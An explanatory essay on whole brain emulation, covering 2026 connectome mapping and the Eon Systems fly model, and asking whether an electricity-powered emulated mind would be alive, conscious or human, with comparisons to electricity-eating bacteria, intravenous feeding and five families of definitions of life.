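# Energy, hardware and definitions of life: would an emulated mind be alive or human?

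## What is an emulated mind, and what would it run on?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain as a computer program, in enough detail that the running program thinks and acts as that person did. The result would be an emulated mind, or emulation. No human emulation exists. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the engineering in a 2008 "roadmap". Philosophers have argued about the outcome for longer, largely because an emulation would differ physically from a person in two ways. It would run on computer chips instead of brain cells, and it would use electricity instead of glucose for energy.

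The word "emulation" is stricter than it sounds. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take over a distinction from the roadmap. A simulation of a brain, in their usage, matches the brain's outputs by any means at all. An emulation matches them because it carries out the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but a question about a childhood event that the diary omits will most likely produce an invention, whereas an emulation would either reach the stored memory or report that there is none. (Philosophers also use "simulation" for anything that represents a process without being an instance of it. In that sense it remains open whether an emulation is "only a simulation".)

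### From tissue to program

The work starts with a scan. In the method behind nearly all existing maps, technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve cell, or neuron, through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes, such as merging two cells into one. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons touch which others and at how many contact points (synapses). The procedure destroys the brain and misses a lot of information, including how strong a signal passes at each synapse and how the synapse changes with learning. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want recordings of activity from the same brain while the animal is alive.

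The next step is to build a model in which each neuron in the diagram has an equation. In one of the simplest, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the voltage $V$ across the cell's membrane obeys $\tau \, dV/dt = -(V - V_{rest}) + RI$, where $I$ is the incoming current, $R$ the membrane's resistance, $V_{rest}$ the resting voltage and $\tau$ a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a pulse to its neighbours and resets. Richer models track the separate ion channels in the membrane, or let synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful copy needs. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain wiring at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

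Finally, a computer runs the model, updating all the equations together in small time steps. The model also needs a robotic or simulated body that sends it signals from the eyes and skin, along with hormones and other chemical signals, and receives commands for the muscles. For a mammal-sized brain, memory and fast connections between chips are tighter limits than raw speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need roughly $10^{14}$ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end graphics processor can calculate that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

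### How far this has got by late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The field's complete wiring diagrams come from small animals. The oldest, from 1986, is of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Models now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours in a simulated body, but Davy Deng, another of the MIT researchers whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, says that scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to do so.

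The largest complete maps are of the fruit fly. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, appeared in 2024. Two maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The first, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, came out in June from a team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton. The second, published on 3 September, is of a male fly and has 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (2026), in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, estimates that the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work, even with AI tracing most of the cells. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the mapmakers' near-term targets are larval zebrafish and a small related fish called *Danionella*.

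In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, made the boldest claim so far, that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video a virtual fly walks, cleans its head with its forelegs, turns towards a smell, extends its proboscis and eats. Its brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, built from the female map. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the model are measured and which are assumed. Only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. Machine learning predicted from the images which chemical each synapse uses. The threshold, the time constant and the membrane resistance in the equation above each have a single value shared by every neuron in the brain, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

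Still, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons sends activity through the network to the motor neuron that unfolds the proboscis, as happens when a real fly meets a sweet drop. Shiu's group tested such predictions by using light to activate the corresponding cells in living flies, and some held while others failed. The link between brain model and virtual body is harder to assess. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the brain, which was not new, but had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Nobody can tell from a video how much of the walking comes from the fly's wiring and how much from what the engineers added. Whether the system counts as an emulation depends on the "chosen level of biological detail". It has a fair claim at the level of which neuron excites which, but none at the level of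 learning or of the chemicals that shift a whole brain from one state to another.

The gap is wider for mammals. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a much bigger model of mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, has run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model is not a copy of any individual mouse's cortex, because its builders drew on databases of cell types and connections, and no whole mouse cortex has been scanned at that resolution. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

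Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain, with its tens of billions of neurons, would still cost trillions of dollars. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, describes a route to a full mouse map in about five years and predicts a human brain on a computer within decades, though not in the next few years. The McGovern Institute, however, estimates that the mouse map alone will take ten to fifteen years.

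A "digital twin" of a brain is not necessarily an emulated mind. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain, which The Transmitter describes in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Its MRI scans measure blood oxygen and blood flow and cannot resolve single neurons. The project may be useful to neuroscience, but it would not reproduce the cells and connections of anyone's brain.

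### Why anyone expects a person at the end of it

The expectation that a successful emulation of a human brain would have a mind rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes its owner wince, complain and want it to stop. *What is Whole Brain Emulation*, an introduction by the advocacy group Carboncopies, says that emulation depends on such a view. The standard formulation comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose argument Shores (2011) sets out in *Misbehaving Machines*. Two systems are "functionally isomorphic" if the states of one correspond to the states of the other in a way that preserves how those states relate. A computer could be functionally isomorphic to a machine of cogs and wheels, or to clerks with pencils and paper. Putnam concludes that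 any system functionally isomorphic to a human brain has a mind like ours. Shores explains the idea in terms of black boxes whose inputs and outputs agree, but Putnam's definition is stricter, because the internal states must correspond too. The definition of emulation has the same requirement. The diary-trained language model could match a person's outputs for a while, but its internal states would not correspond to those of the person's brain.

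Substrate independence is the related claim that thinking and computing do not depend on any particular kind of physical material. Hardly anyone disputes this for computing, because the same program runs on chips of quite different design, but whether it holds for thinking is disputed. An emulation would still need a machine and power whenever it ran, although Carboncopies describes substrate independence as becoming "autonomous from our physical bodies", which might suggest a mind free of matter.

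Under functionalism, the emulation would have a mind. The further claim that this mind would be the *same person's* usually comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Shores quotes his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which rejects the idea that a person lasts only as long as the body's material does. For Moravec, the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and the machinery underneath is incidental: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." His evidence is that the body replaces its atoms over a lifetime, so that by middle age none of the original ones remain and only the pattern has persisted.

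Even if the biology is right, this shows less than Moravec wants. The body replaces carbon with carbon and protein with protein, and does so itself, which shows that the particular atoms don't matter but not that the *kind* of material doesn't. Moravec still needs functionalism for that further step. His wording also includes the body, whereas an emulation copies a brain and uses a substitute for the rest. Still, the pattern view explains why people who hold it regard an emulation as a way to survive and consider its energy source largely irrelevant.

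### Four questions in place of one

People who ask whether an emulation would be "really alive" may be asking whether it meets a biological definition of life, whether it is conscious, whether it is human, or whether it has moral status. A being is conscious if it has any experiences at all, and it has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone could wrong it.

Being alive, being human, being conscious and being capable of being wronged are different properties. A bacterium feeds, repairs itself and divides, and biologists count it as alive. But it is not human, few people suppose that it feels anything, and people don't usually think that killing it wrongs it. A dog is also alive and not human, but it is almost certainly conscious, and most people think that cruelty wrongs it. Saqib makes the general point in the student essay *Consciousness and the Self* that a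 definition of consciousness is not yet a definition of the human, since animals may meet it. An emulation might be conscious without being alive.

Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that a very detailed simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious. She added that if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, she would not be "alive in a meaningful sense", because she is her body as much as her thoughts. Her reasons concern what makes a life worth having, such as her ties to other people and to the natural world, which are not part of a biologist's definition of life.

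The four questions are easy to confuse because everything people have so far agreed to call conscious was also alive, so they never needed to separate the questions in ordinary speech. An argument that an emulation is not alive therefore doesn't settle whether it is conscious or what moral status it has without a further premise, such as that only living things can feel. Some philosophers hold that premise, but it needs its own defence.

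### What would be alive, and what would power it

"It" could also refer to any of three things: the program, which is a stored file of instructions and data; the process, which is that program running; or the machine, which is the hardware that runs it. The program could sit on a disk for a century without running. Two machines could run it at once, making two processes from one program, and a process could stop on one machine and continue on another. Fugaku, which ran the mouse cortex simulation, also does work for astronomy, weather research and drug discovery, so it would be odd to claim that the machine itself was temporarily part of a mouse.

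In a bacterium, the same cell takes in food and acts, but an emulation divides these roles between hardware and software. The machine draws the current, while the process running on it does the thinking, if anything does. Someone who says that an emulation "feeds on electricity" is therefore applying a fact about the hardware to what may be the software. A definition of life that requires feeding may give different answers for the machine and the process.

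"Power source" is ambiguous too. It can mean where the energy began, such as sunlight or the splitting of uranium atoms. It can mean the form in which the energy arrives, such as glucose and oxygen in the blood for a brain, which uses about twenty watts, or electric current for a chip. It can also mean what the system does with the energy. These can vary independently. A server wired to solar panels and a person eating bread both use energy from sunlight, but receive it in different forms. Someone who eats lettuce grown under lamps powered by a nuclear plant takes in energy that began in a reactor, but it still reaches the brain as sugar.

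Neurons and chips also use energy for different purposes. A neuron uses energy for signalling, because it must pump ions back across its membrane after each pulse, but it also uses some to make proteins and renew the membrane. A chip uses its energy to switch transistors. All of that energy ends up as heat, and none of it goes into building or repairing the chip.

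## Does it matter whether the energy comes from food or from the grid?

A person lives on food, and nearly all food starts with a plant growing in sunlight. An emulation would run on electricity from the grid. One natural view is that this difference matters because eating makes a person part of a web of plants, animals and soil organisms that have fed on one another for hundreds of millions of years, and a server is outside that web. On this view, an emulation is an appliance rather than part of the living world, no matter how well it talks.

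The feeling that the source matters mixes a claim about where energy originates with a claim about what a body does with it. The argument from origin is that living things run on sunlight captured by other living things, an emulation would not, and so an emulation would not be alive. Someone can reject this argument and still deny that machines live. Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, dispute that anything other than a biological organism can be alive, but they also dispute that form and function are independent of matter. That objection is about what a machine is made of, whatever powers it. The argument from origin is weaker because it is wrong about both electricity and living things.

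### From sunlight to a neuron, and from a power station to a chip

In a wheat leaf, chlorophyll absorbs light and gives up energised electrons. The leaf replaces them by splitting water, which releases oxygen, and it uses the energy to build sugar from carbon dioxide. The plant stores the sugar as starch in its grain. When someone eats bread, enzymes in the gut cut the starch into glucose, and the blood carries the glucose to the brain. Brain cells strip electrons from the glucose and pass them along a series of proteins to oxygen. The electrons' movement pushes protons across a membrane inside the cell, and as the protons flow back they turn an enzyme that makes ATP, the small molecule that powers most of a cell's work. A neuron's main ion pump uses one ATP molecule to move three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in.

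A coal-fired power station burns coal to boil water, and the steam spins a turbine. The turbine turns a magnet inside coils of wire, which drives an alternating current through them. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near the customer. The server's power supply converts the current to direct current, which reaches the processor at roughly one volt and switches billions of transistors. Nuclear stations also boil water to turn a turbine, while wind and falling water turn one directly. A solar panel needs no turbine, because light frees electrons in the silicon, much as it does in the leaf's chlorophyll.

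The share of the world's electricity that traces back to sunlight depends on the mix of power stations. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, puts renewables at 33.8% of generation in 2025 and coal at 33.0%, the first time in a century that renewables have led coal. By the International Energy Agency's count, coal was just ahead, with both at about 34%, according to Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026). The table below uses Ember's figures, mostly from its *World* (2026), with the gas figure taken from Down To Earth's *Solar meets 75% of new electricity demand as gas loses ground*. The rows for "other" sources are calculated by subtraction.

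| Source of electricity | Share of world total, 2025 | Where the energy began |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 33.0% | Sunlight, captured by ancient land plants |
| Gas | 21.8% | Sunlight, captured by ancient plankton and plants |
| Oil and other fossil fuels | 2–3% | Sunlight, captured mostly by ancient plankton |
| Hydro | 14% | Sunlight, which evaporates the water that falls as rain |
| Nuclear | 8.9% | Uranium nuclei, older than the Sun |
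| Solar | 8.7% | Sunlight |
| Wind | 8.5% | Sunlight, which heats the air unevenly |
| Bioenergy, geothermal and other | 2–3% | Sunlight for bioenergy, the Earth's internal heat for geothermal |

About 88% of the world's electricity comes from fossil fuels, hydro, solar and wind, which all get their energy from sunlight. Fossil fuels supply 57%, and as with food, photosynthesis captured their energy and living things stored it. Burning coal also resembles what a brain does with glucose, since both combine carbon compounds with oxygen that photosynthesis released. More than half of the world's electricity therefore has the biological origin that the argument attributes only to food, although photosynthesis captured the energy a few hundred million years earlier.

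Nuclear and geothermal power are exceptions. The energy in uranium dates from violent events among earlier stars, and geothermal heat comes partly from the Earth's formation and partly from radioactive decay in its interior. A defender of the argument could use these cases to argue that an emulation is lifeless when a reactor powers it. But a process running on a server in Poland, where coal is the largest source of electricity, would then pass the test and fail it after moving to France, where reactors supply most of the electricity. The process could move mid-conversation with every step of the computation unchanged. A single grid's energy mix also changes between noon and midnight. Being alive doesn't seem to be something a system could lose at sunset because a solar farm had stopped producing.

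Getting energy from the same original source as living things is also not enough to make something alive. A wood-burning steam engine runs on sunlight that a tree recently captured, and nobody thinks the engine is alive.

Some classifications depend on a thing's origin. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of who printed it, and biologists assign an animal to a species largely by its ancestry, which doesn't depend on where its food came from. Similarly, an emulation's origin as a copy of a particular person's brain may well bear on whether it is human, but the source of its electricity is not part of that origin.

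### A brain's daily energy in two units

Food labels and electricity bills use different units, which makes the two supplies look more different than they are. For a brain that uses about 20 watts, the sum over a day is

$$20\ \text{W} \times 24\ \text{h} = 0.48\ \text{kWh} \approx 410\ \text{kcal},$$

because one kilowatt-hour equals about 860 kilocalories. That is roughly the energy in 100 grams of sugar, or what a two-kilowatt kettle uses in a little over 14 minutes. (It is not a forecast of an emulation's electricity bill. Computers able to run a brain-sized model would draw far more than 20 watts.)

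A joule from food does as much work as a joule from the grid, but growing food loses much more of the sunlight along the way. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that allow a comparison by land area. Wheat yields about 1,390 kilocalories of food per square metre per year, averaged over world production, so supplying a brain's 20 watts for a year takes about 108 square metres of wheat. Solar farms convert only 4.1 to 5.6% of the sunlight falling on their land, well below the 20% or so that a panel achieves in standard tests, because of gaps between panels, dirt, heat and losses in the electronics. Even so, where a site receives 1,500 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre per year, two to three square metres of solar farm would supply 20 watts on average.

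The sum leaves out the carbon, nitrogen and minerals that food supplies along with energy. A body uses these to build and replace its parts. Electricity supplies only energy, and this difference matters more than where the energy comes from.

### Living things that don't depend on sunlight

Some microbes live on chemical energy without light. At hot springs on the deep-sea floor, some get their energy by reacting hydrogen, hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron from the rock with substances in the seawater. These microbes are an imperfect counterexample to the argument from origin, because they often use oxygen, which comes from photosynthesis nearer the surface.

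A South African gold mine provided a cleaner case. Chivian, Brodie and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental Genomics Reveals a Single-Species Ecosystem Deep Within Earth*, filtered about 5,600 litres of water from a rock fracture 2.8 kilometres underground and sequenced the DNA that they collected. More than 99.9% of the microbes in the water belonged to one species of bacterium, *Candidatus* Desulforudis audaxviator. The water is at about 60°C, and it contains hydrogen because radiation from the surrounding rock splits water molecules. The bacterium obtains energy by reacting that hydrogen with sulphate:

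$$4\text{H}_2 + \text{H}^+ + \text{SO}_4^{2-} \rightarrow \text{HS}^- + 4\text{H}_2\text{O}.$$

*Microbial habitability of Europa sustained by radioactive sources*, a paper on whether similar microbes could live on one of Jupiter's moons, traces the bacterium's energy to the decay of uranium-238. The bacterium and a nuclear-powered server would thus both use energy stored in uranium nuclei, although the bacterium depends on slow natural decay, while a reactor splits the nuclei in a chain reaction.

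Chivian's group inferred this way of life indirectly, from the genome and the chemistry of the water, without growing the bacterium in a laboratory. They found genes for every process it would need to live alone, including fixing carbon and nitrogen. They also found genes for taking in sugars and amino acids, so it may feed on dead cells in more crowded places. They could not rule out other organisms that clung to the rock or were small enough to pass through the filter. These doubts do little to support the argument from origin. The bacterium lacks a complete set of defences against oxygen, which suggests that its ancestors had long been cut off from the surface. If Chivian's group are right about its energy, it is alive and sunlight plays no part in powering it.

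### Bacteria that live on current

Someone might accept all this but object that the gold-mine bacterium at least takes in chemicals, as a person does, and that electricity is too unlike food. This objection concerns the form in which the energy arrives rather than where it began. In a Tokyo experiment described in *From chemolithoautotrophs to electrolithoautotrophs*, Ishii, Kawaichi and colleagues (2015) worked with *Acidithiobacillus ferrooxidans*, a bacterium that normally takes electrons from dissolved iron. They washed the iron out of the culture and put the cells in a reactor with a conducting glass electrode as the only source of electrons.

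No current flowed without bacteria, but with them it rose to about seven millionths of an ampere over 20 hours, in close proportion to the number of cells on the electrode. When the experimenters sterilised the cells with ultraviolet light, the current fell to almost nothing within six hours. They also kept cultures for eight days with the electrode either on or disconnected, and measured how cloudy the liquid became, which indicates how many cells it holds. Only the connected cultures grew.

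Ishii's group then used chemical inhibitors to trace where electrons from the electric current go inside the cell. Most of them pass to oxygen, which releases energy and builds up protons on one side of a membrane, just as in the brain cell. The bacterium uses this stored energy to raise other electrons to a higher energy, and these help turn carbon dioxide into the organic matter it needs to grow.

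The growth experiment was small, with three connected cultures and two disconnected ones, and the cells still needed oxygen from the air. *Current understanding of electroautotrophy and its relevance in astrobiology‐related research* (Wang and Lau Vetter, 2025) reviews several species that manage without oxygen, including *Thioalkalivibrio nitratireducens*, which can live on an electrode using nitrate instead. Evidence is still building that one of the best-known species, *Candidatus* Tenderia electrophaga ("electrophaga" means roughly "electricity-eater"), uses electrode current to fix carbon. *Metatranscriptomics Supports the Mechanism for Biocathode Electroautotrophy by “Candidatus Tenderia electrophaga”* (Eddie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents its findings as support for that hypothesis.

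Wang and Lau Vetter's classification sorts microbes by energy source into those that use sunlight, those that use chemical compounds and those that use a cathode, the electrode that supplies electrons. All of them are living organisms, and the energy source determines only what kind of feeder each one is. Some can even move between categories. Researchers have grown *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a photosynthetic bacterium, in the dark on electrons from a neighbouring species. Microbiologists consider it alive whether it runs on light or electricity.

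### Eating what electricity has made

People can eat food whose energy has come through a power line. Leger and colleagues analyse a process in which solar panels generate current, the current splits water to make hydrogen, bacteria grow on the hydrogen and carbon dioxide from the air, and a factory extracts their protein. They write the overall efficiency as a product:

$$\eta_{\text{food}} = \eta_{\text{pv}} \times \eta_{\text{ec}} \times \eta_{\text{bio}} \times \eta_{\text{filter}} \times \eta^{*}.$$

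Here $\eta_{\text{pv}}$ is the solar farm's efficiency, 4.1 to 5.6%. Making hydrogen retains about 70% of the electrical energy ($\eta_{\text{ec}}$), the bacteria store about 32% of the hydrogen's energy in their own substance ($\eta_{\text{bio}}$), and extracting the protein retains about 55% of that ($\eta_{\text{filter}}$). The last factor, $\eta^{*}$, is the share of electricity left for making hydrogen after capturing carbon dioxide, stirring and cooling the tanks, and drying the product, which is 64 to 83% across the processes compared. About 0.4% of the sunlight's energy ends up in the food. Leger and colleagues calculate that the process would still yield more calories and protein per square metre than any staple crop. They use published measurements and leave out the energy needed to build the factory.

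Excluding the solar farm's losses, converting electricity to food is 8 to 10% efficient. Supplying the 0.48 kilowatt-hours a brain uses each day would take about five or six kilowatt-hours of electricity, before any losses in the eater's body. An emulation's hardware would use the electricity directly, while a person would need bacteria in a tank to turn it into food first. The electricity doesn't have to be solar. If it came from a nuclear reactor, a person could live partly on energy that had never been sunlight, as the person eating lamp-grown lettuce does.

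Food of this general kind is already on sale. The Finnish company Solar Foods makes Solein, a yellow protein powder made of killed cells of a bacterium that grows on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Food Ingredients First's *Solar Foods’ Solein gains positive EFSA opinion as Fazer prepares EU launch* (2026) reports that a snack bar containing it went on sale in Singapore in 2024 and that an American company announced a protein powder with it in June 2026. On 9 November 2026 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that Solein is safe under the proposed conditions of use, and Solar Foods (2026) expects the remaining steps to European authorisation to take seven to nine months. Eating Solein would not make people less alive, because their cells would break down its protein as they break down the protein in beans.

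### What the body does with its supply

The arguments from the energy's origin and from the form in which it arrives both fail. A better argument is that it matters how a system obtains and uses its energy. A wolf hunts and a bacterium swims towards nutrients, whereas technicians plug a server in.

The part about obtaining energy is wrong, because some people can't feed themselves at all. *Updates in Intestinal Failure Management*, a medical review, recounts how Stanley Dudrick, then a trainee surgeon at the University of Pennsylvania, raised beagle puppies to adulthood between 1964 and 1966 entirely on nutrients infused into their veins. In 1967 doctors in Philadelphia gave the treatment to its first patient, an infant with intestinal atresia, a blockage or gap in the gut present at birth. *Growth and development of an infant receiving all nutrients exclusively by vein* (1968) is an early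 report of such a case, in a newborn girl. Before this treatment, doctors regarded intestinal failure as incompatible with life, but patients can now live with it for years.

Intravenous feeding changes who does the work of getting energy to the brain, but not the energy's origin or form. The glucose in the bag usually comes from a crop, and it still reaches the brain as glucose. A baby on a drip doesn't find, chew or digest anything, and she depends on a pump, a pharmacy and a hospital's electricity. She is plainly alive and human, so if an emulation is not alive, the reason can't be that other people keep it supplied.

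The hospital supplies the nutrients, but once they are in the baby's blood, her own cells turn the glucose into ATP and the amino acids into muscle, and she grows. Similarly, Ishii's group supplied current to the bacteria on the electrode, and the cells used it to make more cells, whereas a processor on the same mains supply would not build anything with it.

The original claim is partly right, because a person's body uses its energy supply to build and maintain itself and a present-day computer does not. The difference is easy to see with food, which provides building materials as well as fuel. But running on electricity doesn't rule out self-maintenance, since *Acidithiobacillus* bacteria can maintain themselves on electric current, carbon dioxide and a few dissolved salts.

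Every known cell, including those on the electrode, stores energy in ATP and similar molecules, and a chip does not. But all known cells descend from a common ancestor, so they may have inherited this chemistry without life requiring it. A defender who wants to tie life to this chemistry needs a definition of life that requires it.

The surviving claim is also only about the machine, and it leaves open whether the process running on it could maintain itself in some sense of its own, for example by keeping an energy budget inside the program. The claim could also stop being true of the machine. Suppose a data centre had robots that made new chips from raw materials, replaced the failed ones and repaired themselves. It would be much closer to the bacterium on the electrode than any present-day server is, and it could run on exactly the same current.

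## Which definitions of life would an emulation meet?

Someone who wants to tie life to the chemistry of cells can choose from many definitions. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135, including the physiologist Claude Bernard's "Life is creation"; the earliest dates from 1855. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from experts in different disciplines and found that they vary gradually from one to the next, with no consensus. Still, most definitions fall into a few groups, and an emulation fits some groups better than others.

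To compare the definitions, suppose that an emulation of an adult woman runs in an ordinary data centre on grid electricity, and technicians replace the chips that fail. The program reproduces how her neurons fire and how their connections change as she learns. It leaves out how the cells make proteins and renew their membranes, because the engineers could reproduce her thinking without these processes. A simulated body supplies sights and sounds, and the operators keep an exact backup.

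### Five families of definition

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wanted to explain how organisms stay orderly when most things run down. Thermodynamic definitions usually go back to his 1944 book *What Is Life?* On these definitions, a living thing maintains its order by drawing usable energy from its surroundings. In modern notation, the entropy $S$ of a body (roughly, its disorder) changes at the rate

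$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{d_iS}{dt} + \frac{d_eS}{dt},$$

where $d_iS/dt$ is the entropy that processes inside the body produce, which is never negative, and $d_eS/dt$ is the entropy that flows in from outside. A body can stay as orderly as it is only if $d_eS/dt$ is negative enough to cancel what it produces. Animals manage this by eating food and giving off heat and waste. The trouble is that a candle flame also keeps its form while fuel and air pass through it. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *What is Life?*, gives vortices and convection cells as further examples, and Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, add that thermodynamic definitions have difficulty excluding crystals.

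The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti was looking for the simplest system that would count as alive. His "chemoton", first proposed in 1971, couples a metabolism, a membrane and a molecule that carries information. The metabolism makes material for the other two, so the whole system can grow and divide. Viruses are hard to classify by this standard because they use their host's metabolism and have none themselves. Bedau treats them as borderline, but the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze counts them as clearly alive in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026).

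The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to say what makes a single organism a unit, without mentioning its ancestors or offspring. They defined a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own components and its own boundary, and called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A possible counterexample comes from Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, who discuss dust grains suspended in electrically charged gas. A flow of ions holds the grains together in filaments and helices, the grains in turn channel the flow, and the structure falls apart as soon as the flow stops. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that such a plasma forms and maintains its own boundary, but they don't claim that it is alive. (The plasma doesn't make its own dust, so a strict reader could deny that it produces itself.)

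Origin-of-life researchers have increasingly adopted a Darwinian definition, which the biochemist Gerald Joyce published in 1994: "Life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution." Joyce told Leslie Mullen, in an interview for NASA's astrobiology website, that the definition came from a group discussion around 1992 and that he thinks he suggested the phrase "self-sustaining chemical system." NASA needed a working definition because it searches for life on other worlds. Darwinian evolution occurs when things reproduce, their offspring inherit differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. The standard counterexample to the definition is the mule, which is alive but sterile.

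Other biologists have given up on a single criterion and made lists. Daniel Koshland's "seven pillars" (2002) were meant to cover life anywhere: a program, improvisation (changing the program through mutation and selection), compartments, energy, regeneration, adaptability, and seclusion (keeping the cell's chemical pathways from interfering with each other). Koshland regarded all seven as essential. Cluster definitions are looser, because a thing can lack some of the listed properties and still be alive. Bedau quotes a list of eight hallmarks from Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin:

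- being a process
- self-reproduction
- storing a description of oneself
- metabolism
- interacting with the environment
- having interdependent parts
- staying stable under disturbance
- belonging to a population that can evolve

Financial markets and the World Wide Web have many of life's hallmarks. Few people would call either alive, although Bedau has argued for doing so. He also objects that a cluster definition can't explain why these hallmarks occur together.

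### The verdicts

The table applies each definition separately to the machine and to the program running on it.

| Definition | Does the machine meet it? | Does the running program meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic (Schrödinger) | Yes, loosely | Doubtful | The machine draws current and gives off heat, but the program has no energy supply apart from the machine's |
| Chemoton (Gánti) | No | No | The program carries information, but nothing here has a metabolism that builds a membrane |
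| Self-production (Maturana and Varela) | No | No | Factories make the chips, and an operating system that engineers wrote keeps the program separate from others |
| Darwinian, in Joyce's full wording | No | No | Chemical reactions do not carry out the program's reproduction, and people keep it supplied |
| Darwinian evolution alone | No | Depends on the copying | Exact copies do not vary, but copies that pass on what they have learned might qualify |
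| Seven pillars (Koshland) | No | No | The program clearly has a stored plan and adaptability, but has the others only in weaker senses or not at all |
| Cluster (Farmer and Belin) | No | Borderline | The program has about five of the eight hallmarks, but not metabolism or an evolving population |

An emulation would meet five hallmarks of life: it would be a process, store a description of itself, interact with an environment, have interdependent parts and cope with some disturbance. Self-reproduction is arguable, since the operators could copy the program or the emulation could learn to copy itself.

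Most of the negative verdicts arise because the engineers copied how the woman's brain thinks and left out how it stays alive. This would be a problem even for people who think life doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. Christopher Langton, who helped found the field of artificial life, wrote that "Life is a property of form, not matter". Bedau calls this view functionalism about life, by analogy with functionalism about the mind, and finds it promising. But he notes that it leaves open *which* processes matter. A functionalist about both life and mind could conclude that the emulation thinks but isn't alive, because it carries out the processes of thought but not those of growth and repair. Engineers could add a model of every cell's chemistry, and the dispute would then be about whether a modelled metabolism counts as a metabolism.

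Loosening the terms of a definition can also easily turn a "no" into a "yes". Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, combine Koshland's and NASA's criteria with functional ones under the name "Life\*". To test for one criterion, "adaptive self-maintenance", they corrupted some of a neural network's training data and checked whether the system could detect and quarantine the bad examples, which they compare to an immune response. An emulation could easily do something similar, and spam filters already do. But an immune system protects the body that produces it, and quarantining data doesn't build or repair anything, so the comparison gives little reason to call either one alive.

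### What the word "chemical" does

Joyce's definition requires a living system to be chemical, which excludes the emulation regardless of its other properties. This requirement might rest on evidence that only chemical systems can be alive, or it might just be a decision about how to use the word "life".

Cleland and Chyba distinguish stipulating a definition from discovering what something is. A geometer can stipulate that a triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides, and no observation could prove this wrong. "Water is H₂O" reports what chemists found when they investigated a substance people already knew. If biologists had shown in the same way that life can only be chemical, Joyce's wording would be a good reason to deny that an emulation is alive. Otherwise, it excludes software only by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about silicon-based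 life, which someone could exclude by defining living things as "carbon-based reproducing entities", though anyone who disagreed would have no reason to accept that definition.

The chemist Steven Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, gives a good defence of the word "chemical". He says that the definition reflects what the people who wrote it believe to be possible. They can imagine beings of pure energy, and if they met one and it talked to them, "we would instantly revise our definition to include them". They leave such beings out because they don't believe that any exist. On Benner's account, then, "chemical" expresses a belief about the world that could turn out to be false, and isn't a mere stipulation. But he admits that the belief is based only on Earth's life. According to Gizmodo, he and Paul Davies have discussed evolving machines from *Star Trek* that are informational or electromechanical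 rather than chemical.

This defence makes it circular to use the definition as an argument against software life, because anyone who thinks software could be alive already rejects the belief behind the word "chemical".

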